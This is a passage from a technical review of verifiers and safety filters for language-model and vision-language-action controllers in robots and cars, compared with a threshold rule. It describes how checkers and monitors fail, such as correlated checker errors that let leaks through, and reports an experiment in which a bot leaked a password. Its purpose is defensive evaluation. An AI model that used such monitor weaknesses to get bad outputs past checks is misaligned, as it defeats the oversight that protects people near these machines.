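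On a physical arm, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60 per cent of runs and OpenVLA alone in 35 per cent, across four tasks with unfamiliar objects, instructions or surroundings. With 40 runs per method, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain is about 4 to 46 percentage points. In SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates the same type of arm, RoboMonkey raised the average success rate over four tasks from about 38.5 to 47.5 per cent. On ten longer simulated tasks, it raised the average from 49.8 to 56.5 per cent, after Kwok and colleagues had fine-tuned the verifier for those tasks.

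An older verifier, V-GPS, did worse on the physical arm than no verifier, with a success rate of 30 per cent. In a separate test on recorded data, its choices moved further from the recorded actions once it had more than eight candidates, while RoboMonkey's choices kept improving up to 64. V-GPS's decline is the effect described in the previous section, where taking the maximum of more scores favours candidates that the scorer overrates.

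Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSpace*, got a smaller gain from RoboMonkey. They reran it on the same four simulated tasks with eight candidates, and OpenVLA's success rate rose from 37.0 to 40.5 per cent. One reason may be that Kwok and colleagues tried several numbers of candidates in simulation and reported the best result for each task.

Zhao and colleagues' verifier, VeriSpace, learns from the same kind of comparison but also receives a depth map of the scene. It locates the relevant objects and describes their positions before giving a score. With eight candidates, it raised OpenVLA's success rate from 37 to 55 per cent, but only to 42 per cent without depth information. Going from 8 to 32 candidates added just one percentage point. The gain was much smaller with π0-FAST, a stronger model, whose success rate rose from 57.0 to 60.5 per cent.

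Zhao and colleagues also ran six tasks on a physical arm, 50 times each. Averaged over the tasks, π0-FAST succeeded in 57.3 per cent of runs alone and in 72.3 per cent with VeriSpace. (The paper gives the first average as 58.3, which does not match its figures for the individual tasks.)

Both verifiers score actions by their closeness to one recorded movement, so grasping a cup from the other side could get a low score even if it works equally well. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) trains its verifier similarly but can combine the candidates, giving more weight to those with higher scores, instead of executing only the best. This may smooth out small errors, but combining two good paths could produce one between them that leads into an obstacle.

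### Scores learned from success and failure

A verifier can also learn from the robot's own attempts. Engineers let the robot try a task many times and label every action in a run with the run's final outcome. These labels are crude, since a perfect approach to an object is labeled a failure if the robot later drops it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, reduce this problem by giving some moments more weight in training. While the arm moves through free space, the candidates are nearly identical and the choice hardly matters. Just before a grasp or a placement, they differ more. For every recorded state, Park and colleagues sample 32 candidates and measure how widely the VLA's internal representations of them spread. The weight of the state is then

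exp(0.5 × z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the spread exceeds the average for that run. A state one standard deviation above average counts 1.65 times, and one equally far below counts 0.61 times. To test the idea, they took 500 simulated states and measured how much the best candidate improved the chance of success over a random one. The correlation with the spread was 0.49, so the spread is a useful but rough guide.

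On four physical tasks with 16 candidates per decision, DIVER raised the success rate of π0.5 from 58.3 per cent (56 of 96 runs) to 71.9 per cent (69 of 96). The same verifier without the weights reached 65.6 per cent (63 of 96). A 95 per cent interval for DIVER's gain over π0.5 alone is about 0 to 27 percentage points. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, DIVER raised the success rate from 43.1 to 54.7 per cent. Picking one of the 16 candidates at random gave 44.1 per cent, so the gain came from the scores.

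In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used HDH, a verifier with fewer than a million parameters, to choose between only two candidates per decision. HDH also receives observations and actions from up to three earlier decisions, which may help it distinguish a finished step from a failed attempt. On three physical tasks with 50 runs each, it raised the success rate of π0.5 from 44.7 to 67.3 per cent. If HDH made no difference, a gap this large would arise about once in 8,000 experiments. On one task, taking a cube out of a drawer and closing the drawer, the rise from 38 to 52 per cent could easily be chance.

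In simulation, HDH raised the success rate from 78.8 to 82.3 per cent, while random selection between the two candidates gave 77.5 per cent. The success rate was 80.3 per cent when the verifier did not have the information from earlier decisions. HDH needs a separate verifier for each task, while DIVER uses one for all the tasks in a benchmark.

### Do external verifiers fail on unfamiliar tasks?

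Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* that external verifiers need extra training and fail to generalise to unseen conditions, such as new objects or instructions. Their method, MG-Select, uses the VLA's own confidence instead of a separate verifier.

MG-Select calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the full input (P) and once with some of it hidden (Q), for example the instruction. It then measures how far apart the two are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

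Σ Q × ln(Q / P)

If there are two possible tokens and Q gives each 50 per cent, the divergence is 0.51 when P is 90 and 10 per cent, and 0.02 when P is 60 and 40 per cent. A high value means the hidden information strongly affects the model's token probabilities. MG-Select usually adds up the values for the first five tokens of each candidate and executes the candidate with the highest total.

The value for the first token is the same for every candidate, because there are no earlier tokens to make them differ. A score that uses only this token cannot rank the candidates, which makes it a useful control. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the success rate was 44.1 per cent with this score and 48.1 per cent with a five-token score, so the ranking helped. On the SIMPLER tasks, the success rate was 52.1 per cent with the first token only, 50.3 per cent with five tokens and 46.9 per cent for the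 original model. The gain over the original model there probably came from Jang and colleagues' extra fine-tuning or from sampling, rather than from the ranking.

On a physical arm, MG-Select raised success on familiar objects from 37.5 to 47.9 per cent, again with extra fine-tuning. On two tasks with new objects, it raised success from 53.1 to 71.9 per cent without extra fine-tuning, but this gain could be due to chance because each version had only 32 runs.

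The claim about external verifiers fits V-GPS, which made OpenVLA slightly worse on unfamiliar tasks, but not RoboMonkey's result on the same tasks or VeriSpace's later results. On two physical tasks with new objects and positions, VeriSpace raised success from 53 to 71 per cent, with 100 runs per version. This was at least as large as the gain on the four familiar tasks, from 59.5 to 73.0 per cent. Park and colleagues also report that a verifier trained on one category of kitchen task, such as opening and closing things, transferred to others, such as operating controls. HDH offers little evidence on transfer, since each of its verifiers handled only the task it was trained on.

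The claim is therefore too broad, although some verifiers generalise badly. RoboMonkey gained only about one percentage point when Zhao and colleagues ran it on their own physical tasks. All these tests also used "unseen" in a narrow sense, to mean new objects, positions or instructions for a robot arm that was still picking things up and putting them down.

Direct comparisons of selection methods show little difference in success rates. Jang and colleagues tested RoboMonkey's verifier against MG-Select with four candidates each, and they succeeded 50.7 and 50.3 per cent of the time, respectively. Park and colleagues found a larger advantage for DIVER on the kitchen tasks, where it succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time against 51.3 for MG-Select. But those tests used π0.5, which does not provide token probabilities, so they had to approximate MG-Select's score. With OpenVLA, which generates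 tokens, DIVER was only one percentage point ahead.

### Time per decision

The table gives the results on physical robots and the time for one decision. The times come from different models and hardware, and some were measured in simulation, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Candidates | Success without selection | Success with selection | Time per decision with selection |
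|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonkey | 16 | 35.0% | 60.0% | 0.65 s |
| VeriSpace | 8 | 57.3% | 72.3% | 0.62 s on one GPU, 0.28 s on eight |
| DIVER | 16 | 58.3% | 71.9% | about 0.21 s |
| HDH | 2 | 44.7% | 67.3% | 0.72 s, including the simulator |
| MG-Select, familiar objects | 4 or 8 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 0.88 s with four |
| MG-Select, new objects | 4 or 8 | 53.1% | 71.9% | 0.88 s with four |

The time added to a single query matters more than the total time. OpenVLA alone takes about 0.13 to 0.15 seconds per decision on the hardware that Kwok and colleagues used. RoboMonkey takes 0.65 seconds, more than four times as long, and spends over half of that on scoring. DIVER spends nearly all of its time sampling 16 candidates, and its verifier takes about a millisecond. HDH adds 5 per cent to the 0.68 seconds of a single query, partly because it samples only one extra candidate.

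A general-purpose model is much slower as a judge. Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra choose between the same two candidates. Each decision took 27.7 seconds with GPT-5 and 7.4 seconds with GPT-6 Astra, and neither had a higher success rate than HDH. A simulated run can require up to 65 decisions, so judging could take up to 30 minutes per run with GPT-5 and 8 minutes with GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the two models received less detailed information about earlier decisions and GPT-5 completed only 60 runs.

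A robot arm above a table can usually pause while it waits for a decision, but the warehouse robot from the first section, driving at 1.2 metres per second, would travel 0.78 metres during one RoboMonkey decision. Requesting movements in chunks helps because the robot can carry out the rest of one chunk while it waits for the next. In the physical tests of HDH, a chunk of eight movements lasted about half a second, and the system requested the next chunk two movements before the end, which covered about 0.13 seconds of the wait.

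### Ranking without a threshold

All five systems execute the highest-scoring candidate without applying a threshold, so they never abstain. If 60 per cent of the candidates for a difficult grasp would fail, two independent candidates both fail 36 per cent of the time, and the robot then executes a bad one even if the ranking is perfect. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) separates this cause of failure from poor ranking by testing whether a set of candidates contains a successful action and whether the score distinguishes that action from the others.

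HDH would be the easiest to turn into a threshold rule because its score estimates the chance that the run will succeed if the robot executes this candidate and the VLA then continues alone. For example, a designer could stop the arm whenever no candidate scores above 0.3. A low score for every candidate may also mean that the run has already gone wrong, which is another reason to stop. But Hsieh and colleagues tested only the ranking, so a designer would first need to calibrate the threshold.

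The other scores have no natural zero point. RoboMonkey and VeriSpace learn from comparisons between pairs, so they share the drawback discussed earlier for reward models. Without its weights, DIVER's score would be zero when an action is equally typical of successful and failed runs. With the weights, zero no longer has that meaning, and Park and colleagues recommend using the score only for ranking. MG-Select's divergence measures how much the input affects the action, not the action's chance of success.

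The main results for all five are success rates, which don't measure safety. In the simulated tests of HDH, a run succeeds when the objects reach their required final arrangement, so a robot that hits the cabinet on the way but still puts the bowl in the drawer gets full credit. VeriSpace prompts its verifier to consider collision risk, but the training labels depend only on how close an action is to the recorded one.

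### A driving system with hard limits

*Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that ranks candidates and also has absolute limits. At each step, a language model (DeepSeek V3.2) picks one of seven manoeuvres, such as slowing down or changing lanes to the left. Software then supplies three or four versions of that manoeuvre, such as gentle, normal and hard braking. A world model, a learned simulator of traffic, predicts the next second for each version.

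Every version gets a penalty based on d, the smallest predicted distance to another road user in metres:

(100 if d is below 3) + max(0, 8 − d)² + a penalty for leaving the lane

Suppose the car stays in its lane and the predicted distances for gentle, normal and hard braking are 2.5, 4 and 6 metres. The penalties are 130.25, 16 and 4, so the car brakes hard. If every version breaches a critical limit, a rule overrides the ranking, for example with an emergency stop. Another rule skips the predictions if a frontal collision is imminent.

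The system compares all the versions, whereas the threshold rule accepts the first one that passes. If all the versions are too dangerous, the system executes none of them. It does not query the language model again within the same step, but it includes the result of the check in the next prompt so the model can respond to it then.

The limits are only reliable if the predictions are accurate. After one second, the world model's predicted positions are wrong by 0.85 metres on average, so the actual distance could be below 3 metres when the predicted distance is 3.5. When the prediction fails completely, the system uses the middle version of the manoeuvre if there is one.

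Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trips with each version of the system, and this time they did measure safety.

| Measure | Language model only | With world model and hard limits |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a collision | 0.40% | 0.20% |
| Trips that reached the destination | 30.2% | 51.1% |
| Average share of the route completed | 61.2% | 80.1% |
| Hard-braking events per route | 207.4 | 24.6 |
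| Stop-sign violations per route | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The collision rate fell by half, but only from four trips with a collision to two, which could easily be chance. The improvements in arrivals and hard braking are much too large to be chance. Stop-sign violations rose ninefold, more than the greater distance driven can explain. Almost half of the trips still did not reach their destination, and a car that stops early has fewer chances to collide.

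The simulator also gave the system the exact positions of all other road users, so the test did not include perception errors. Sun and colleagues do not report the time per decision. The simulator advances in step with the controller, so a slow answer from the language model would not have caused a collision, although it might on a real road.

### Errors over a whole run

A small error rate per decision can become a large one per run. If each decision has an independent chance p of producing a bad action, the chance of at least one bad action in N decisions is

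1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 1 per cent and N = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. At RoboMonkey's speed, 300 decisions take a little over three minutes. The table also includes 75 decisions, the most that fit into one of the physical runs with HDH.

| Chance of a bad action per decision | At least one in 75 decisions | At least one in 300 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52.9% | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 25.9% |
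| 0.01% | 0.7% | 3.0% |

To keep the chance of executing at least one bad action below 5 per cent over 300 decisions, the rate per decision has to be below 0.017 per cent, or about one in 5,850. The filter from the earlier arithmetic, with a budget of five, lets a bad candidate through 4.5 per cent of the time. In the running example, this is the rate for a whole run because the robot receives its weights only once. A robot that used the same filter for 75 decisions would execute at least one bad action in about 97 per cent of runs.

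The same formula helps explain how choosing between two candidates can improve results so much. If every physical run with HDH took 75 decisions, each with the same independent chance of ruining the run, success rates of 44.7 and 67.3 per cent would correspond to error rates of 1.07 and 0.53 per cent per decision. Halving a small error rate would therefore be enough to produce the whole gain. The real rates are probably somewhat higher, because successful runs end in fewer than 75 decisions.

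Errors on real robots are not independent, which can make the risk per run much lower. If all the bad actions occur in one run out of ten, and 10 per cent of the decisions in that run are bad, the average error rate is still 1 per cent per decision. But only about 10 per cent of runs contain a bad action, instead of the 95 per cent expected if errors were independent. A designer who knows only the average error rate per decision therefore cannot calculate the risk per run and has to measure complete runs.

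Many bad actions are also reversible. A robot arm that misses a cup can take new images and try again, but one that knocks the cup off the table usually cannot. The error rate that matters most for safety is the rate of irreversible errors, which a success rate does not measure.

Some decisions within a run also matter more than others, as DIVER's training weights reflect. A system could save time by drawing two or three candidates first and more only if they disagree, which would concentrate the queries on moments such as a grasp. It would still miss cases where all the candidates agree on a wrong movement.

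## How other output filters compare

The threshold rule checks each candidate with one score and samples again after a rejection. Other filters use a stronger check, do something different after a rejection, or both.

### Several checkers that vote

The simplest way to strengthen a check is to repeat it. Watts and Sokol do this in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, with a method they call repeated checking with regeneration. One language model writes an output, and m copies of a checking model each vote on it. The output passes if at least k of them approve. Otherwise the first model writes a new output, and the process repeats until one passes, with no query budget or fallback.

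If each checker independently approves an output with probability p, the output passes with probability

Σ C(m, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to m

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to pick i checkers out of m. The table applies this to checkers with s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, for the easy input (a = 0.7) and the hard one (a = 0.05) from earlier.

| Checkers | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Precision, easy input | Precision, hard input |
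|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% | 95.5% | 32% |
| Two of three must approve | 97.2% | 2.8% | 98.8% | 65% |
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| All three must approve, shared misreading | 72.9% | 6.6% | 96.2% | 37% |

If the checkers' errors are independent, requiring a unanimous vote of three makes even the hard input fairly safe. But a system allowed five attempts would abstain on that input 83 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent with one checker.

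The last row uses the earlier example of a shared misreading, in which one checker has f = 0.1 on average but accepts 90 per cent of the candidates that rest on the misreading. When three checkers must all accept a candidate, 73 per cent of these still pass, so three checkers are hardly better than one.

Watts and Sokol ran two experiments with old models. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's second answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. With six checkers, 15.6 per cent of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a customer-service bot based on GPT-3.5 leaked a password in 11 of 50 trials. With six checkers, 3.2 per cent of 1,000 accepted replies leaked it.

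The paper gives the rule as four approvals out of six, but its numbers fit three out of six. In the maths task, a single checker approved 20.6 per cent of wrong answers and 72.9 per cent of right ones. With these rates, the formula gives 3.7 per cent wrong answers if four approvals are required and 15.5 per cent if three are. The paper's reported prediction is 15.5 per cent.

The password experiment also shows what correlated errors can do. The bot wrote 1,137 replies, of which 168 leaked the password, and 32 of those leaks passed. That is 19 per cent, about the same as the 18.4 per cent that a single checker had approved in the first sample. Independent verdicts with three approvals out of six would have let through about 8 per cent. The vote rejected only one harmless reply, so it helped good replies to pass without stopping more of the bad ones. (The single-checker figure rests on only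 11 leaks, so it is rough.)

To allow for such differences, Watts and Sokol also made a more cautious estimate, giving each sampled output its own approval rate. The predicted failure rates were 17.2 and 4.2 per cent, slightly above the measured ones. They extrapolate from this estimate that reaching one failure in a trillion would take about 109 times the resources of an unchecked answer in the maths task and 160 times in the password task. This is a large extrapolation from samples of 100 and 50 outputs, which would probably contain no rare failures.

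The proof that the failure rate can fall this far assumes that the output with the highest approval rate is safe. If a bad output gets more approvals than any good one, adding checkers and requiring more approvals makes the bad output more likely to be the one that passes.

### Path sets and handover to a person

A filter can also use the spread of plausible answers to decide whether the machine should act at all. Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025), in *SafePath*, built such a filter for language models that plan a car's path:

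1. A version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on driving data, proposes several paths for the next three seconds and explains each one.
2. A second model receives the paths as a multiple-choice question. Software reads the probability it gives to each letter and keeps every path above a threshold, which comes from conformal calibration on 5,000 cases.
3. If one path remains, the car follows it. If several similar paths remain, it follows the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If the paths differ too much, or none remains, a person takes over.

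For example, if the letters A to D have probabilities of 55, 30, 10 and 5 per cent and the threshold is 25 per cent, only A and B remain. If both mean gentle braking, the car picks one. If A means braking and B means changing lanes, the person decides.

The conformal step is meant to ensure that the remaining set contains a safe path with probability at least 1 − α. But the car follows only one path, and the set may also contain unsafe ones. Doula and colleagues argue that similar paths are about equally safe. However, they measure similarity with a model that compares texts, and two lists of coordinates can look nearly identical as text even if one describes a path that clips a parked car.

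The guarantee also requires the first model to propose a safe path. In the coverage test, the researchers added the recorded path to the candidates, so the test excluded cases with no safe candidate. Even then, coverage was 3 to 13 percentage points below its target.

On nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives, the average collision rate was 0.13 per cent, compared with 0.44 per cent for GPT-Driver, an earlier language-model planner. Most of the improvement came from the collision prediction in step 3, which reduced the rate to 0.20 per cent even without the conformal step.

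It is unclear how much the conformal step added. The main text gives the final collision rate of 0.13 per cent for α = 0.3, but the appendix gives it for α = 0.5 and lists 0.20 per cent for α = 0.3, the same as without conformal prediction. At α = 0.5, the guarantee would allow the set to lack a safe path half the time, so it can't explain such a low collision rate.

Doula and colleagues set the similarity requirement low enough that the car never needed a person, so none of these results tests the handover. With a stricter requirement, the car would have handed 35 per cent of decisions to a person at α = 0.1.

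Recorded traffic cannot react to the planned path, so the SafePath evaluation also used a simulator in which each decision affects the next. SafePath had an average success rate of 98 per cent, against 73 per cent for GPT-Driver. There were only ten sequences of 100 decisions each, so 98 per cent cannot be the share of complete sequences that succeeded.

### Computing every state an action could lead to

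A reachability filter computes a set that contains every state the action could lead to and checks whether that set touches an obstacle, rather than estimating how likely the action is to be safe.

Suppose a robot knows its position to within 5 centimetres and plans three steps of 30 centimetres, each of which may be off by up to 2 centimetres. It will end up between 79 and 101 centimetres from its estimated start. If an obstacle begins at 100 centimetres, the plan fails the check, even though the most likely end point is 10 centimetres short of the obstacle. With steps of 29 centimetres, the range is 76 to 98 centimetres and the plan passes.

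*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh et al., 2025) uses reachability analysis to filter plans from GPT-4o. The filter uses 600 recorded steps of the robot's motion, rather than a physical model, to fit a linear approximation around each planned step. It then enlarges the predicted set of states to allow for measured fitting errors, noise and gaps between the recorded points.

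If the set touches an obstacle, software gradually adjusts the planned speeds and turning rates until they no longer touch. If the software finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which, like every safe plan, ends with the robot stopping.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a safe state and can remain there. If it has a safe plan at one step, then at the next it either gets a new safe plan or continues with the old one, so it always has a safe plan.

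The proof assumes that the noise stays within known limits and that the recorded data cover the robot's behaviour well enough to bound how sharply that behaviour can change. It also assumes that the robot detects all obstacles immediately and can brake to a stop. The obstacles must not move, so the proof does not cover a person who walks into the robot's path.

If these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers every run, not just the average, and doesn't depend on the quality of the language model. The filter prevents collisions but does not ensure that the robot reaches its goal, so a robot that never moves would satisfy the guarantee.

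Hafez and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and on a physical model car, and report no collisions. One check took from 0.04 seconds, with three obstacles and a three-step plan, to 0.22 seconds, with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. GPT-4o could supply at most about 1.5 plans per second, so generating a plan took longer than checking it. A simpler filter that looked only one step ahead needed less computation, but it had to keep the robot 0.5 metres from obstacles instead of 0.1, and there were still some collisions.

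In the running example, the filter would have to check the plan that the MPC computes at each step, not the seven weights.

### Replacing the action instead of blocking it

For a machine that cannot simply stop, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a risky action with a recovery. It relies on a quantity from control theory, the safety value:

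safety value = the largest possible minimum distance to failure from now on

"Largest possible" means the system does everything it can to stay safe. If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Unlike an ordinary distance check, the safety value accounts for the distance the warehouse robot needs to stop. If a pallet is 0.8 metres away and the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop with its safety margin, the safety value is 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15 metres. The robot is not touching the pallet yet, but it will violate the margin whatever it does.

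ReGuard estimates the safety value that would result from each proposed action. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. If not, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest value. A Llama model with one billion parameters learned both tasks by trial and error in a simulator, using the actual distance to obstacles as the training signal rather than a judgement of the text.

The main test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed past two obstacles and can steer left, right or straight on. When ReGuard did all the steering, the car reached its goal in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A guardrail with access to the exact state succeeded in 85.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 per cent, though newer models might do much better.

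ReGuard recognised 99 per cent of safe actions but only 56 per cent of unsafe ones, which corresponds to s = 0.99 and f = 0.44. A threshold rule with the same error rates would have a precision of only 84 per cent at a = 0.7.

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with flag-and-block, the usual approach in chatbots. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to recognise actions that would cause a failure at the next step. The simulation stopped whenever the classifier raised an alarm. This gave the lowest failure rate of all, because the car could not crash after the simulation stopped. But the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail, and a real car cannot just stop in the middle of the road. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each language model it protected.

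Adding a trained recovery policy to the one-step classifier barely helped, because the classifier often raised the alarm when a collision was already unavoidable. The threshold rule would have the same problem in a moving vehicle if its threshold ruled out only immediate failures.

In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model. Successful runs rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent and failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. ReGuard gave advice at 62 per cent of the steps. Its prompt included the correct steering direction, so this test measured whether it could step in at the right time and persuade the driver. ReGuard has no formal guarantee in either role.

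### Simulation before deployment

When a language model adjusts a controller, there is often time to simulate the change first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, do this for machines that pull a continuous sheet of material over motorised rollers. The controller has to keep the sheet's tension close to a target between each pair of rollers. The language model proposes new controller settings, and each proposal has to meet three conditions in simulation:

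- The motor commands stay within their limits and do not change too abruptly.
- A combined measure of tracking error, overshoot and settling time is better than with the current settings.
- The largest tracking error stays within a tolerance when the properties of the simulated machine vary.

The second condition works like a threshold that becomes stricter with every accepted improvement. If a proposal fails, the machine keeps its current settings while the model revises the proposal. This is a good fallback as long as the machine already runs acceptably.

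In one test, two rounds of changes reduced the typical tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons, compared with 1.62 for model predictive control (MPC). In another, the sheet's speed suddenly increased tenfold, and three rounds reduced the error from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons, compared with 1.01 for MPC. The final settings benefited from feedback from earlier rounds on the target machine.

The target machine was also a simulation. It differed from the one used for the checks, for instance with a friction coefficient of 15 instead of 10, so the method can tolerate some modelling error. But both simulations use the same equations, which assume that the sheet never slips on the rollers. If a real sheet slipped, the checks would not predict the effect. Li and colleagues plan tests on physical machines.

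For the robot with seven weights, this check is the threshold rule with a simulated rollout as its score, plus two conditions. The robustness condition would be a useful addition, because a list that works at only one level of friction may fail on a floor with different friction.

### A threshold on every token

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same loop as the threshold rule, including its fallback, but applies it to each token instead of the finished reply, with a budget of K candidate tokens at each position.

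The score estimates how likely the complete reply is to be safe if the model continues normally after this token. A small neural network calculates it from the model's internal activations, so the method doesn't work with models that are available only through a provider's interface.

If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent and scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 removes the second token and raises the probabilities of the other two to 86 and 14 per cent. In the running example, the second weight penalises leaving the permitted region. Such a filter might reject a zero for that weight before the model writes the other five, but it would first need many robot runs to learn the score from.

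The method guarantees a limit on how often the filter interferes with replies that would have been safe anyway, but it gives no guarantee against unsafe outputs. To set the threshold, the designer collects replies known to be safe, records the lowest score in each, and uses conformal risk control to limit how many fall below the threshold.

This guarantee limits how often the filter needlessly changes safe replies, rather than how often it accepts unsafe ones. If the score is poor, even safe replies will score low at some point. Calibration then lowers the threshold to avoid changing them, and more unsafe replies pass. Limiting needless changes may be the right priority for a chatbot, but on a robot a needless retry usually only wastes time, while a false acceptance can cause damage.

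The tests used chat prompts, not control tasks. They also compared the threshold with controlled decoding, which uses the same scores but multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ × score), so low-scoring tokens become less likely but remain possible. With λ = 2, the second token in the example would still have a 14 per cent chance. The table gives the share of harmless replies for three sets of prompts. In the columns marked "noisy", the researchers added random errors with twice the standard deviation of the scores.

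| Prompts | No filter | Threshold | Reweighting | Threshold, noisy | Reweighting, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The threshold did better than reweighting in 14 of the 15 combinations of prompts and noise level that Einbinder and colleagues tested. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because reweighting used its mildest setting, while the threshold allowed changes to between 45 and 85 per cent of safe replies. The same Llama model also labelled the training data and judged the results, so the filter could have learned that model's blind spots.

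Surprisingly, the threshold still worked with so much noise. One likely reason is that each token received its own random error, and these errors partly cancel out over a long reply. A systematic error, such as a high score for every list that misreads the user's priorities, would not cancel out.

### The same scores under different rules

The comparison with reweighting keeps the scores fixed, so any difference must come from the rule and its settings. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) made a similar comparison for whole answers in *Safety Game*, applying both ordinary thresholds and their own rule to scores from Llama Guard 3. Their rule recovered 81 more answers that were safe by human standards than the best threshold filter did at any cutoff.

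One alternative filter considers all the candidates together, including a safe default such as a refusal. It measures how much more helpful and how much riskier each candidate is than the default. It then solves a small optimisation problem to find the most helpful mixture of candidates whose average added risk stays below a limit. If no candidate fits within the limit, it uses the default.

A simplified case shows how this can beat a threshold. Suppose the limit is 0.2. Candidate A adds 0.4 in helpfulness and 0.1 in risk, and candidate B adds 0.9 and 0.5. A threshold on risk accepts only A, for a helpfulness of 0.4. A mixture that uses A three times out of four and B once has exactly the permitted average risk:

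0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2

Its average helpfulness is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.525.

Limiting the average risk may be reasonable for a chatbot with many users. It is harder to justify for a robot, which in a quarter of cases would run a candidate known to carry more than twice the permitted risk. A designer could adopt the comparison with a safe default but limit the risk of each candidate separately. For the seven weights, this would mean using a new list only if it is predicted to perform better than the tested default list and adds no more than a set amount of risk.

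Changing the selection rule can also make results worse. In an additional SafePath test at α = 0.3, picking a random path from the remaining set led to a collision rate of 0.37 per cent. Always taking the path with the highest probability raised the rate to 0.47 per cent, so the second model's confidence was evidently a poor guide to safety within the set. Choosing the path with the fewest predicted collisions gave a rate of 0.20 per cent, but this rule used a different score.

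None of the control studies in this section uses the threshold rule as a baseline. They compare their filters with other planners, one-step checks, flag-and-block or conventional MPC. The robot experiments in the previous section ranked candidates without a threshold, so no study here directly measures how the rule compares with, for example, a reachability filter on the same robot. A fair test would give each filter the same candidates and report how often it abstains, because a system can easily lower its failure rate by stopping, as flag-and-block does.

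### The threshold rule in front of a formal filter

A designer doesn't have to choose between the threshold rule and a formal filter, because they can do different jobs. In the running example, a layered system could work like this:

1. Before the robot starts, the threshold rule samples lists of weights and accepts the first with a high enough predicted score. If none passes, the system uses the tested default list.
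2. At each step of the run, the MPC uses the accepted weights to compute a plan.
3. A reachability filter checks the plan before the motors receive a command. If necessary, it corrects the plan or substitutes the previous safe one.

On easy inputs, the model's list is bad in 30 per cent of runs without the threshold rule and 4.5 per cent with it. When the list is bad, the reachability filter still prevents collisions if its assumptions hold, but the robot may stop repeatedly and never reach the target. The threshold rule, as the first layer, therefore mainly protects performance, because the reachability filter protects safety as the last layer.

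With this division, the safety proof still holds if the predicted score is wrong or if the model, prompt or threshold changes. The designer should calibrate the threshold from runs with the reachability filter switched on, because the filter's corrections change the robot's movements and therefore the realised score.

The MPC and the reachability filter both rely on the robot's position estimate, so the layers are not fully independent. The last layer's records can help monitor the first, because frequent corrections after a high predicted score suggest that the score is unreliable or that conditions have changed.

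If the language model proposes plans directly, the reachability check can go inside the query loop. The system then samples plans until one passes, and continues with the previous safe plan if none does. As long as the assumptions hold, no plan that could cause a collision can pass, so f is 0 and extra attempts no longer add false acceptances. For the hard input with a = 0.05 and s = 0.9, where "bad" means that a plan could cause a collision, the system accepts a good plan within five attempts 21 per cent of the time and never accepts a bad one. At f = 0.1, it would accept a bad plan 36 per cent of the time.

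Time then limits how many plans can be sampled. At 1.5 plans per second and up to 0.22 seconds per check, three attempts take between two and three seconds. By then, the previous safe plan may already have brought the robot to a halt. Correcting one plan, as Hafez and colleagues do, will often be faster. Sampling again makes more sense when the plan needs a different route rather than a small adjustment.

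The table compares the filters, but the times come from different tasks and hardware. The times for the threshold rule are from the earlier example, with two seconds per candidate and half a second per score.

| Filter | Information needed | Guarantee and its assumptions | Action on refusal | Language-model queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | a score for each candidate | none by itself; calibration of the whole loop can bound false acceptances if new tasks resemble the calibration tasks | sample again, then use the fallback | 1 to n; 1.5 on average in the example | 3.8 s on average, 12.5 s at most |
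| Repeated checking | checkers that approve good outputs more often than bad ones | failures can become arbitrarily rare if verdicts are independent and the most-approved output is safe | sample again without limit | 7 or more per attempt with six checkers; 2.4 attempts on average in the maths test | one generation and one round of checks per attempt |
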